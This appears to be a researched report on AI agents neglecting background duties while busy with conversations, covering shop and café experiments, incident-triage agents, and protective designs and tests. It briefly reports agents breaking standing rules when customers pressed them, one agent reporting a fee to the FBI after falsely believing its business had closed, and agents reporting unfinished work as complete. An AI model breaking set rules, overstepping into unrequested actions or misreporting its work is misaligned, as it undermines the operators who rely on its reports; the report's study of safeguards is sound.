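It lost money, but Anthropic reports that it successfully monitored the inventory and ordered more when products ran low. So a model now several generations old kept up at least one background duty while employees chatted with it and tried to make it misbehave. Anthropic gives no figures for how promptly it reordered.

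Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, in which Claudius now had a manager, another Claude agent called Seymour Cash. The two discussed business in their own Slack channel. Staff sometimes found in the morning that the agents had chatted all night and drifted into talk of "eternal transcendence". One of Cash's messages mentions 12 hours and 47 minutes, but the figure may not be accurate, since the same message celebrates an "infinite pipeline" of sales.

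Each agent was waiting for the other's next response, so the chats count as live interactions. But Anthropic does not mention any order, delivery or customer message that either agent missed because of them. There may have been little to miss at night. The business opened a shop in London, where 9 a.m. is 1 a.m. in San Francisco, but Anthropic does not say whether the shop had opened by the time of these chats.

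Hours of these chats seem more likely to have filled the agents' context windows and crowded out useful information than to have held up other work. The chats consisted of many short messages, so a harness could have delivered a customer's question between two of them. Anthropic eventually stopped the chats with firmer prompts.

Both agents broke standing rules when customers pressed them. In the first phase, Claudius announced that it would stop offering discount codes but resumed within days. In the second, Cash was supposed to enforce financial discipline, but it approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused.

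Customers asked the agents for exceptions to the rules, and the agents agreed. Without those requests, they would presumably have kept to the rules. The customers did not take up time that the agents needed for other work. Anthropic suspects that the models' training to be helpful led them to act like a friend who wants to be nice. That tendency led to bad deals in the shop, and it could also lead an agent to answer a tenant before checking the chiller.

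An agent in one of Andon Labs' simulations went further and abandoned its business. In *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview, Andon Labs' founders recall that Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close its vending machine business. The simulation offered no way to do this and kept charging a fee of $2 a day. The model reported the fee to the FBI as cybercrime, and its messages became more frantic when nobody answered. It neglected the business because it falsely believed the business had closed, not because someone was waiting for its next response.

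### Andon Market

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco. The company gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, set the opening hours and hired the staff.

An AI agent's shop had full shelves but no staff on opening day, according to Financial Radars' *AI Agent Opens Store, Forgets to Schedule Staff* (2026), which summarizes a Fast Company report. AllMind's *An AI started and employed an entire store with $100,000* refers less specifically to staffing errors on the opening weekend.

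Neither account describes what Luna was doing when it should have arranged the shifts. It had suppliers and job applicants to deal with, so a conversation could have distracted it. But a shop's manager knows the opening date in advance and has many chances to make a schedule, so one long conversation is unlikely to explain the failure, and poor planning is a simpler explanation.

Luna's other lapse lasted for months. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it, Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*. One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training, but took no action under the employee's contract. Andon Labs finally told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and consider whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and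 carried out.

Luna could find the policy when someone asked, so the policy was still stored. Similarly, models in the TriggerBench conversations could answer a direct question about something they had failed to bring up. But Luna had noticed the lateness, since it gave warnings. It failed to connect the lateness with the rule it had written.

Leniency might also explain some of the delay. Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business*, a post about the shop, that it could fire employees but would first work with anyone whose performance became a problem. An agent's description of its own motives is weak evidence, but this one fits what Luna did. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner.

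Diversion is the least convincing explanation, because no single conversation occupies an agent for months. More likely, the harness never prompted Luna to compare the attendance record with the policy, which a monthly reminder might have fixed.

### The Stockholm café

Andon Labs' café in Stockholm provides the clearest example of a missed background duty. Human baristas make the coffee, and an agent called Mona oversees almost everything else, including hiring and inventory. When the café opened in mid-April 2026, Mona ran on Google's Gemini, according to the Associated Press (2026).

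Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that Mona sometimes missed the daily deadline for ordering from the café's bakeries, and the baristas then had to take sandwiches off the menu. Mona was also exchanging Slack messages with the baristas, often outside their working hours, but the article does not say whether Mona was in a conversation when it missed a deadline.

Andon Labs suspects that Mona's context window causes ordering problems. Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical staff, said that Mona "completely forgets" an old order once it has dropped out of the window. This explanation fits some of the ordering problems much better than others, although Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, quotes it as an explanation for all of them.

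Forgetting earlier orders would explain why Mona sometimes bought too much bread, because it would order the same bread again, but not why an order was late. A late order would mean that Mona had either lost the deadline or had it in context and failed to act on it.

Two of the other mistakes look like bad planning, and a larger context window would not have prevented either. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove. Mona suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven until the staff pointed out that they would probably explode. When fresh tomatoes spoiled too quickly, Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches.

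The late orders probably didn't happen because Mona woke too rarely. Mona worked in a 30-minute cycle, according to Business Today (2026), which blames the cycle for Mona not answering a visitor's email during his visit. (This is the opposite of diversion, because the person had to wait for the agent's schedule.) If the cycle ran all day, Mona woke 48 times between one bread deadline and the next. But waking the agent helps only if something in its prompt then draws its attention to the deadline.

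Andon Labs could test these explanations by checking its logs for whether Mona missed deadlines more often when Slack had been busy in the preceding half hour than when it had been quiet. If so, conversation would be a plausible cause, and if not, lost context or poor planning would be more likely. The company does not seem to have published such a comparison.

The café was still losing money in November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The café could hardly afford to have its agent check on everything more often.

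Andon Labs' latest experiment used much stronger models but provides little evidence about diversion. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each ran five online businesses for 77 hours, and all 15 lost money. The businesses had a duty to deliver every product within 24 hours, but GPT-6.2 Astra, which lost the least, sold nothing and so had nothing to deliver.

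### Agents that investigate alarms

Software companies use agents on systems where delays matter more than in a café. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes one such agent at Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. The agent runs on Kiro, so this is a company's account of its own product.

When an alarm opens a ticket, an ordinary program starts a separate agent session for it. The agent searches logs and other records, tests possible causes and posts a diagnosis with its evidence. Its credentials let it read the company's cloud accounts but not change them, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. In Somarouthu's main example, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning and the diagnosis was ready 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, which is about the median time. The on-call engineer then decided what to do. Only people can resolve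 a ticket or change its severity.

Somarouthu reports no alarm that the agent missed because it was busy. The design makes this unlikely, because the program can start a session for the next ticket while an engineer is still talking with the agent about the previous one. Lost context is a more serious problem. Somarouthu writes that long investigations "die of context exhaustion before anything else", and the team tries to prevent this by loading detailed instructions only when a ticket needs them.

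The engineer can still be diverted, since each diagnosis needs a person's decision. The same is true at LegalZoom, an online legal services company, where a person must approve every change that an agent proposes to production data. An approval can take minutes, and the data may change in the meantime, so the software rereads the record before making the change and rejects the change if the record no longer matches what the agent expected.

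Anthropic has an agent whose job is more like that of the office building's controller. *Claude on call*, another company's account of its own product, describes how Claude watches several Slack channels for alerts about the system that tests and deploys the company's code. Claude decides which alerts can wait until morning and which should wake an engineer. It also answers colleagues in Slack, who can redirect an investigation while it is running. The background duty and the live interactions could therefore compete for the agent's attention, but Anthropic does not explain whether a long exchange in one channel can delay its response to an alert in another.

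A missed alert would not show up in the published results. Claude posts its first analysis a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens, and it wrote the first situation report in "every recent incident that had one". An incident that Claude overlooked might have no situation report, and the second result would then exclude it. Anthropic gives no figure for alerts that Claude missed or handled late.

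The article opens with a problem that a person noticed first. At ten one night, a colleague told the engineer on call that about 44 tests on a new service were not running. Claude traced this to a setting that someone had switched on that morning. Nothing suggests that a conversation had distracted Claude during the day. A test that doesn't run can't fail, so there may have been no alert, just as FirstEnergy's frozen alarm program gave none before the 2003 blackout.

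Palcuie, in *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, is more skeptical. He is an Anthropic engineer who helps keep Claude running, and he told QCon London in 2026 that Claude could not replace the people on call. His doubts deserve some weight because he has less reason than most to understate what his employer's product can do.

Palcuie's main complaint is about Claude's judgment. Claude's servers keep the results of earlier calculations in a cache so they don't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new token. When they lose the cache, they have to redo a lot of work, and the number of requests roughly doubles just as errors appear. Every time Palcuie showed Claude a graph of this, it concluded that demand had risen and recommended more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He could add the lesson to Claude's standing instructions, but he says it would then misjudge other situations.

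People who are tunneling also stick to one explanation for too long, but nobody was distracting Claude here. It looked at the right graph and misread it. In the office building, an agent with this weakness might respond to a pressure warning at once but make the wrong adjustment.

On New Year's Eve, Palcuie asked Claude about a rise in server errors. Claude found a bug in the image processing code, then noticed that about 200 accounts had triggered it by sending exactly 22 images each. These accounts belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created at about the same time, and Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have reported a bug and stopped there. These are one engineer's impressions of models that already have successors, but they don't suggest that agents generally focus more narrowly than people.

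### Why the record may be incomplete

There seems to be no documented case of a language-model agent in charge of electricity, water, transport or hospital monitoring missing a duty while it was busy with something else. The news and the public databases of AI incidents don't appear to contain one.

This is only mildly reassuring, because people still hold the most important duties in the deployments that companies have described, so the agents can't neglect them. Engineers decide what to do about Kiro's tickets. Fortune (2026) reports that even at Andon Market, Andon Labs formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay, so nobody goes without wages if Luna forgets something.

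An omission is also harder to find in a log than a harmful action. If an agent deletes a database, the log contains the command, but a missed gauge reading leaves no entry unless the software also records when each reading was due. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes how the company periodically gave its agents' past inputs and outputs to a reasoning model and told it to look for misbehavior. A reviewer reading such a history might see a polite, accurate answer to a customer without realizing that the agent should have been ordering bread then.

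When someone notices a missed duty, they may attribute it to something other than diversion. Andon Labs attributed Mona's ordering problems to the context window. If the office building's chiller stopped, the maintenance record might show only that the pressure had been too high. To identify diversion, an investigator would need to know when the warning arrived, when the harness passed it to the model and what the model was doing in between. Recorders supplied this kind of detail about the controller at Überlingen, and a harness could log it too. But a federal bureau investigated that collision, which killed 71 people, and a shortage of sandwiches would not lead to a similar investigation.

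## Which designs protect background duties?

To protect a background duty, an engineer has to decide how much of it to leave to the model. If an ordinary program does the whole job, no tenant can delay it. If the model does everything, the engineer can only try to make conversations less disruptive. Most practical designs split the duty between the program and the model, and a controller can use several of these designs at once.

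### Controls that work without the model

The office building's chiller already has a safety switch that no conversation can delay. The switch is an *interlock*, a device that forces or blocks an action whenever a measured condition holds. It protects the chiller but not the tenants, who lose their cooling for the afternoon when it trips. A simple control program could prevent that by lowering the compressor's load whenever the pressure passes the warning limit.

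*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) recommends that every process using AI have a way back to conventional automation or manual control. This guidance on computers that run physical equipment comes from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and seven partner agencies. CISA and ASD's ACSC write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems, because they are not reliable enough and can invent information. The agencies also warn that AI may be too slow for equipment with strict timing requirements.

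The *Simplex architecture*, which Sha described in 2001, is a standard way to use a capable controller without depending on it. The capable controller normally runs the equipment, but a decision program hands control to a simpler, verified backup when the equipment nears the edge of its safe range, as *GURU* (2026) explains. The backup does not have to perform as well as the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this design as separating capability from authority, since the AI can propose anything but keeps control only while the safety conditions hold. *ADMITBench* (2026) mentions a variant called Black-Box Simplex, which would suit a commercial language model because it works even when nobody can inspect the main controller's internals.

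In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) tested a related design on simulated plants. An ordinary program watches for faults. When it finds one, a language model chooses the state the plant should move to, and a second call to the model chooses which pumps and valves to switch on. The plan must then pass a simulation and a set of fixed safety checks. If it fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again. If no plan passes within a set time, a conventional safety system takes over.

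In a simulated plant for mixing liquids, GPT-4.1-mini recovered from all 50 faults and GPT-4o-mini from 41. (The published totals of 60 and 51 apparently each include ten runs without a fault.) The runs averaged 33 and 41 seconds, respectively, which would fit within the chiller's two-minute limit. But the agents had no users to answer, and the monitoring program identified each fault for them.

The time limit protects such a design from diversion. Suppose a backup program in the office building needs 15 seconds to bring the chiller's pressure down. The harness could give the agent 105 seconds to respond before the backup takes over. In the earlier example, two tenants' questions delayed the warning to the model by 140 seconds. With this backup, the chiller would have kept running, and the only loss would have been the chance of a more considered response from the agent.

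A backup covers only the dangers that an engineer foresaw and a sensor can measure, so it would not respond to a tenant's report of a chemical smell. It also needs clear authority over the agent, which the collision-avoidance system at Überlingen did not have over the controller. If the backup lowered the compressor's load and the agent raised it again because a tenant complained about the heat, the chiller could still stop. The backup should lock the agent out of that setting until the pressure is safe.

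### Watchdogs that check the work

Many duties have no dangerous reading that could trigger a backup. For example, if the agent stops reading the gauge, nothing happens at first. A watchdog can catch this because the watched program has to reset the watchdog's timer on schedule. If it doesn't, the watchdog carries out a response an engineer set in advance. According to documentation from CentOS, a Linux project, an external watchdog works even when the system it watches has stopped responding.

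The difficult part of designing a watchdog timer is choosing what should reset it. AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager*, a standard for car software, distinguishes three kinds of supervision. *Alive supervision* checks that a program is still running regularly, *deadline supervision* checks the time between two points in its work, and *logical supervision* checks that the steps happen in the right order. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's computer staff in effect used only alive supervision.

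For the chiller, deadline supervision would measure the time from the pressure warning to the command that lowers the load. Logical supervision would check that the agent then read the pressure again. The evidence should come from the equipment wherever possible, because agents sometimes report unfinished work as complete. A harness could require a new sensor reading with a current timestamp before resetting the timer.

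The watchdog's response matters as much as its timer. Restarting the agent would help if it were stuck, but could erase what it had learned from the tenants. A restart would not help if the same number of messages were still waiting. Paging an engineer leaves the decision to a person, but frequent pages contribute to alarm fatigue. For a duty as simple as reading a gauge, the watchdog could start an ordinary program that does the job itself.

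*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) treats adapting watchdogs and Simplex to language-model agents as an open question, because these agents fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware. This is a serious limitation for duties that require judgment, since a timer can show that the agent answered an alarm within a minute but not easily whether the answer was sensible.

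### Duties stored outside the conversation

Some duties need a language model, because people state them in ordinary language and their triggers are hard to program. An engineer might tell the agent, "When the new valve has passed its test, set the pressure limit back to normal." Software can still keep the list of these duties, so that they aren't lost when the conversation is summarized.

The Prospective Intention Store, which *Making Prospective Memory SLM-Shaped* introduced, records each duty as a trigger, an action and a status (pending, done or canceled). At every step, it goes through four operations:

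1. *Form*: The model finds any new commitment in the text and fills in a record. For the valve, the trigger is the successful test and the action is resetting the limit.
2. *Revise*: The model looks for news that reschedules, changes or cancels a pending duty, and the code updates the record.
3. *Filter*: The code sets aside duties that cannot be due yet. It keeps those that depend on a source nobody has checked, such as the valve's test report.
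4. *Decide*: The model asks for any sources it needs, judges which triggers have occurred and chooses the actions that are due. The code then marks those duties as done.

The code checks triggers that depend on the clock, so the model doesn't have to notice that it is three o'clock.

Bei and colleagues' system, PRO-MEMORY, also separates remembering a duty from deciding to act on it. In its first phase, *formation*, the model records a goal but leaves the exact action open until it is time to act. *Maintenance* keeps the goal and links it to the messages that support it, including later changes. In *cue-guided initiation*, the model compares those messages with the latest event and decides whether to act, look for more information or wait. *Selective enactment* combines the result with the agent's other planned actions, and removes one-time duties after the agent has acted on them.

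The table shows how both systems changed models' scores on PM-Bench, the simulated week of everyday duties. The counts of wrong actions were calculated from the published rates.

| Model (tested in 2026) | System | Set-F1 without it | Set-F1 with it | Wrong actions without it | Wrong actions with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | Intention store | 67.7% | 82.9% | 5 | 7 |
| Gemma-E2B | Intention store | 4.2% | 66.2% | 11 | 12 |
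| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | PRO-MEMORY | 52.2% | 76.0% | 18 | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | PRO-MEMORY | 45.6% | 73.2% | 46 | 6 |
| GPT-4o | PRO-MEMORY | 47.8% | 70.1% | 19 | 5 |

These gains are much larger than those from the heartbeats and to-do ledger, and DeepSeek-Chat's 82.9% is higher than GPT-5.4's best score of 79.1%. The published rates imply that, with the store, DeepSeek-Chat performed all seven duties it had first heard about on an earlier day, compared with three without the store. But it still missed two of the nine duties that later messages had changed. Gemma-E2B, a model small enough to run on a phone or laptop, missed seven of those nine. If a model doesn't recognize that a message has changed the time of a duty, the code can preserve the wrong time.

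Six ordinary memory systems, which store notes and retrieve the relevant ones, lowered DeepSeek-Chat's score to between 46.5% and 58.3%. A note can closely match the current conversation even when its task isn't due. In one of Bei and colleagues' examples, two such systems proposed making a scheduled phone call too early, and one proposed it again after the user had canceled it.

PRO-MEMORY's results suggest that keeping a list is only part of the solution. When Bei and colleagues made the system discard its pending intentions at every new event, the two Claude models' scores fell by only about 2 points each. Removing the links to supporting messages lowered Haiku's score by more than 8 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from making the model decide explicitly whether each duty is due. This would fit the TriggerBench results, in which models could recall instructions they had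 failed to act on.

In the Claude runs, PRO-MEMORY also received feedback from the test's scorer after each simulated day and used it to guide later decisions. A working controller might not have such feedback. GPT-4o gained 22 points on PM-Bench without it, so the feedback can't explain the whole improvement.

Both systems would need changes before they could protect a chiller. The intention store marks a duty as done after one action, so an instruction to read the pressure every ten minutes would need a new record after each reading. PRO-MEMORY distinguishes recurring duties from one-time ones, but its last phase first accepts the actions that the agent proposes in response to the current event, then adds remembered duties if there is room. PM-Bench lets a model take several actions at once, so the order rarely matters there. If a controller could do only one thing per step, an answer to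 a tenant could displace the pressure reading every time.

The intention store also slows the controller down. DeepSeek-Chat took 16.4 minutes to complete the 80 steps with the store and 1.3 minutes without it, or about 12 seconds per step instead of one. The simulation pauses until the model responds, but a real chiller would keep running during the delay. A harness could avoid some of the delay by checking the clock triggers itself and calling the model only when a duty is due.

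### Watching and talking at the same time

A stored duty still has to wait for the current step to end. AsyncLLM, built by Yakushev and colleagues, avoids this by running several threads of the same model at once. Each thread writes to its own block of memory, and a developer decides which blocks the others can see. The threads share the model's internal record of the text, so they can read one another's work without exchanging messages. This goes further than AgileThinker, in which a fast thread reads a slower one's plan. In the office building, one thread could monitor the chiller while another talked to tenants, and the monitoring thread could see the report of a chemical smell as soon as it arrived.

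Yakushev and colleagues tested this on 34 monitoring tasks, in which an agent read a computer's logs as they came in and looked for problems such as a program using more and more memory. The table gives the results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. A *model pass* is one run of the network, which can produce a token for each of several threads.

| Design (tested in 2026) | Correct answers | Average share of log seen before answering | Model passes |
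|---|---|---|---|
| One thread, answers at the end | 61.8% | 100% | 8,452 |
| One thread, may answer early | 47.1% | 58.7% | 6,641 |
| Parallel threads | 55.9% | 55.5% | 3,837 |

The parallel design found problems far earlier than the agent that waited for the whole log, and got only two fewer tasks right. Its lead of three tasks over the other early-answering agent could be luck. It also used fewer model passes, which is a more convincing advantage because it reduces delay.

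The monitor got distracted even though it had its own thread and nobody was talking to it. It spent so long on unrelated details in the logs that it fell behind, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. To prevent this, Yakushev and colleagues had to add a paragraph telling the model to consider only problems with resource use and to keep its reasoning short. Letting a chiller thread read all tenant conversations would give it more distractions, but if it couldn't read them, it would miss the mention of a chemical smell.

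The threads also share a processor. A single thread produced 96 tokens per second, while eight threads produced 438 in total, or about 55 each. The chiller's thread would therefore write at little more than half its normal speed when seven others were busy. Parallel threads are also a poor substitute for an interlock because, as Yakushev and colleagues warn, a fast thread may take a harmful action before a slower monitoring thread can stop it.

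### When the waiting user comes first

When several threads or agents share a computer, the software that serves the model decides which requests to process first. Much of this software prioritizes requests from a person waiting for a reply. This is sensible for a chatbot but can cause attention diversion in a controller.

*Superfluid* (Rathnayaka, Manchanayake and colleagues, 2026) describes a server with four priority classes (interactive, completion, agent and background). If an interactive request arrives when the server is full, the server suspends a request from the lowest class and later resumes it from the same point. On a laptop with eight busy agents, the first token of the reply to a new chat message arrived in 1.5 seconds, compared with 291 to 612 seconds with three other servers.

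If the building's engineer put the chiller's agent in the "background" class because nobody was waiting for it, a question about the parking garage could suspend the response to a pressure warning. Superfluid moves waiting requests up one class at a time so none waits forever. This would be enough for a monthly energy report, but it doesn't guarantee that a duty with a two-minute deadline will finish in time.

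The engineer can reverse the order, because Superfluid sets the class for each session or access key. The chiller could get the "interactive" class and the tenants the "background" class. The names would be misleading, but the warning would go first. The class should depend on how much harm a delay would cause, and whether a person is waiting is only a rough guide to that.

Reversing the order is not always enough, because the software may be unable to interrupt a conversation quickly. *Maestro* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheduler for groups of agents that suspends background work only between calls to a model, because interrupting a call requires closer integration with the software that runs the model. In a simulation with a heavy load, the scheduler met 73.6% of its response targets, compared with 50.0% for a version of earliest-deadline-first scheduling. But if replies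 to tenants were the background work and each took up to 90 seconds, a pressure reading due every 60 seconds could still be late.

*FlowPrefill* can interrupt a model much faster, but only while the model is reading a prompt. Hsieh, Zong and colleagues (2026) report that the pause takes less than 4.5 milliseconds. FlowPrefill doesn't interrupt a model that is writing its answer, so a long reply to a tenant could still delay a background duty. Its tests also gave chat messages the strictest targets. With the smallest model, a chat reply had to begin within a quarter of a second, while a file summary could take six seconds to begin.

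FlowPrefill's rule for late requests would be worse for a controller. The scheduler estimates whether each request can still meet its target and puts those that can't behind all those that can. Among the late requests, the one due earliest goes last. Hsieh and colleagues found that this let the server meet more targets under heavy load, because it spent less time on late requests. But a late pressure reading is still worth taking, and it becomes more urgent the longer it waits. Under this rule, a steady stream of new chats could postpone it indefinitely.

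All of these systems also need the duty and the conversation to be separate requests. If one agent handles both in a single session, a pressure warning waiting in the harness hasn't reached the server, so the server can't give it priority.

### Making conversations wait

When there is too much work to do on time, the harness has to shed load. It should do so automatically, since even Claude Opus 5 put urgent work first and explicitly deferred the competing task only about half the time. There seem to be no published tests of load shedding in an agent with both background duties and conversations, so the case for it rests on scheduling theory and experience with other computer systems.

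The mildest measure is a *holding reply*, a short message that tells a tenant to expect a delay. In the example with two tenants, a five-second holding reply to the second would have let the agent receive the warning after 65 seconds instead of 140, with 55 seconds to spare. A fixed message from the harness would have needed no model time.

But every holding reply is a promise that the agent must remember to keep. If it tells 20 tenants that it will get back to them, it has 20 more duties to track, and answering them all at once could overload it again. The harness should put these promises in the intention store and work through them gradually.

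The agent could also hand conversations to a person. That works only if the person knows what the tenant has already said and is available, unlike the busy helicopter pilot in Washington. The agent should keep responsibility until the person explicitly accepts it.

If neither measure is enough, the harness can refuse new conversations. It should start refusing at one queue length and stop at a much shorter one, as the router that Mogul and Ramakrishnan modified did. With a single threshold, it could switch between accepting and refusing every few seconds. An outsider could also deliberately try to keep the agent busy, so it would be useful to limit each person's share of the agent's time.

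Any of these measures could delay an urgent message. A tenant who reports smoke must not receive a fixed reply asking for patience. The building could provide a separate emergency number or button that doesn't depend on the agent. A small model that quickly checks each message would catch some emergencies reported through the ordinary chat, but this check also needs a time limit.

### Why not run a separate copy for each duty?

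If a copy of the model is dedicated to the chiller, no conversation would fill its context window or keep it busy with a long reply. The other protections may then seem unnecessary.

This design is probably the right starting point for any duty that an engineer can describe in advance, because it removes the most direct cause of diversion. Kiro's alarm system already does something similar for each ticket.

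Separate copies still need computing power. The laptop in Rathnayaka and colleagues' test was running separate agents, and on the servers without priority classes, a new request waited at least 291 seconds behind them. If that request had come from the chiller's copy, the chiller would have stopped almost three minutes before the copy produced its first word. With 64 simulated users, going from one machine to six cut the median wait for the first token from 99 seconds to 12. But the chiller's copy would need capacity that the tenants' copies could not use, and a company that rents its model from a provider may have limits that all the copies share.

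Copies can also take conflicting actions. In one of Vyas and colleagues' fault scenarios, the mixing plant's main pump had deteriorated, and the planning agent chose a state that avoided it. The agent meant to carry out the plan reconsidered the fault and switched the pump on anyway. When both agents used GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten runs succeeded. The safety checks could reject such a plan, but more than half of the runs that needed a correction never recovered.

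An engineer could prevent many conflicts by letting only one copy change each setting. The tenants' copy would have to ask the chiller's copy for more cooling, and the chiller's copy could refuse. But the copies would then depend on each other's messages, which may arrive too late or leave out something important, such as the chemical smell.

Identical copies are also poor safeguards against one another's mistakes. *GURU* notes that the main concern about shared causes of failure in nuclear plants' digital controls is a software fault that affects every identical copy, and that the established defense is to use different designs. If one copy of Claude misreads a graph of server load, a second copy may well misread it the same way. The chiller's backup should therefore be a conventional program, or at least a different model with different instructions.

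Finally, when the copies need the same processor, setting or engineer, something has to decide between them. Sharma and Shah (2026), in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, propose assigning this to a layer outside the agents, which would also schedule their work, control the traffic between them and prevent any agent from delegating more authority than it has. They have not tested the proposal experimentally. If the layer were itself a language model that read every request, it too could miss a warning because it was busy with other requests.

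An ordinary program would be safer for most of these decisions. It could reserve capacity for the chiller and apply a fixed order of importance, much as the two-task rule in AOS-Bench limited how much GLM-5.3 took on. A fixed order would not be enough if a refrigerant leak and a fire alarm both required the only engineer in the building. The program could call a second engineer, but the building's owner would have to arrange for one to be available.

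## How can an agent be tested for sound prioritization under load?

Whichever design the office building's owner chooses, it should be tested before the first hot afternoon. No existing benchmark would be enough. TriggerBench compared matched conversations but had no running clock. Gaia2 had one but stopped it whenever the agent waited for its user, and AOS-Bench's tasks were all of similar importance. A tester could combine the useful parts of these benchmarks into a protocol for the cooling-plant agent. All figures for the building are again illustrative.

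### Listing what could go wrong

The tester first needs a list of failures to look for. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains how to draw one up with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which assumes that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. One of its examples is the Mars Polar Lander, whose software was supposed to shut down the descent engines on touchdown. Unfolding the landing legs produced false touchdown signals, but the software's requirements did not mention this, perhaps because the software was not supposed to be running yet. The engineers had started it early to even out the processor's load, and it responded to the false signals by shutting down the engines 40 meters above the surface.

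Attention diversion can happen in the same way. A chiller can stop even though the sensor reports the right pressure, the harness delivers messages in order, and the model writes an accurate answer to a tenant.

STPA has four stages:

1. *Losses and hazards*: The owner lists the outcomes to avoid, here a building without cooling and harm to a tenant. A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to such a loss. This building has three: the pressure stays too high for two minutes (H1), the chiller runs below the load the building needs (H2), and a person in danger waits for help (H3).
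2. *Control structure*: The tester draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. The agent sets the compressor's load and receives pressure readings and tenants' messages, while the engineer can overrule the agent.
3. *Unsafe control actions*: For each action the agent can take, the tester asks when it would lead to a hazard.
4. *Loss scenarios*: The tester works backward from each unsafe action to its possible causes.

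Leveson and Thomas list four ways a control action can be unsafe and state that there are no others. The table applies them to lowering the compressor's load.

| Problem | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The agent leaves the load unchanged while the pressure is above the warning limit | H1 |
| Wrong | The agent lowers the load while the pressure is normal, or lowers it too little during a warning | H2, H1 |
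| Mistimed | The agent lowers the load more than two minutes after the warning | H1 |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent restores full load before the pressure is safe, or keeps the load low for hours afterward | H1, H2 |

Each entry describes the actual state of the plant. If the agent wrongly believes the sensor is faulty, that belief is a cause and belongs in the fourth stage.

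An agent could respond late to a warning for several reasons. The harness may have held the warning while the model was writing. The model may also have received it and continued with the tenant. Leveson and Thomas list being "busy with another task" among the reasons a controller ignores correct feedback. Or the agent may have assumed that an earlier command had worked. A separate trial can test for each cause: releasing a warning during a long reply, delivering one together with a tenant's question, and making the compressor ignore the first command.

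STPA is a worst-case method, so the tester can't cross out "missing" just because the chiller has a safety switch. The method also doesn't measure how often a failure will happen, so the building needs trials as well.

Other researchers have applied STPA to AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that STPA is useful even for systems already in service. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) provides prompts that link each part of a control system to typical weaknesses of AI, but it covers only a simple control system and leaves systems with several AI agents for later work. If the chiller has its own copy of the model, the tester would have to add the messages between copies to the diagram.

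### Writing down the priorities

Before running any trials, the owner, the engineer and the building's manager should agree on an order of importance. It might be:

1. Help a person in danger.
2. Respond to a pressure warning within two minutes.
3. Read the pressure every minute.
4. Answer tenants' questions.
5. Write the monthly energy report.

If testers wait until they have seen the results, they may be tempted to excuse whatever the agent did. Writing the priority order down early also exposes conflicts, such as the manager's promise of an answer within a minute. *Async-RBench*, which tests how agents handle late reports from subagents, likewise fixed its scoring rules and their weights before the evaluation.

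The agent's instructions should normally include the priority order. A second set of trials could leave it out to test whether the agent sets sensible priorities itself, which matters because no list covers every situation.

The scoring should allow for different good solutions. An agent might lower the load at once, or send the tenant a five-second holding reply first, and both would meet the deadline. *Async-RBench* checked that its scoring programs accepted equivalent correct solutions and rejected deliberately faulty ones. For the building, the tester could run a few crude programs through the protocol: one that drops every conversation when a warning arrives, one that never drops a conversation, and one that lowers the load every few minutes regardless of the pressure. If any of them scores well, the scoring should be revised.

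The program that always drops the conversation would do well unless the test includes trials where that is the wrong choice. In those trials, a tenant might write that smoke is filling the stairwell and ask which way to go, and the pressure warning would arrive while the agent is answering. The agent should keep helping the tenant and alert the fire service. Ideally, it would also lower the load if it could do so with one quick command, but losing cooling for an afternoon is acceptable.

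Tone should not reveal which tenants are in danger. Some tenants in danger should write calmly ("there's a bit of a burning smell on four, no rush"), and some who are only warm should write in capitals about an emergency. The tester should also report the danger trials separately. If they make up one trial in 20, a program that always abandons the tenant could still score 95% overall.

### Four matched conditions

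The core of the protocol is a comparison of four conditions that are as similar as possible in every other way.

| Condition | Tenants write | Agent has the chiller duty | Pressure passes the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty alone | No | Yes | Yes |
| Conversation alone | Yes | No | No |
| Both together | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Both, no critical event | Yes | Yes | No |

If an agent misses warnings when the duty is its only task, the cause is a lack of skill or speed, not diversion. Any additional misses when tenants are writing are due to diversion. Comparing the agent's answers in the conversation-only and event-free conditions shows whether merely having the duty makes them worse. The event-free condition also shows how often the agent interferes with a healthy chiller.

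The tester should use the same plant data and tenant messages in each condition. Simulated tenants who respond freely would say different things in each run, so it is better to script most of their messages.

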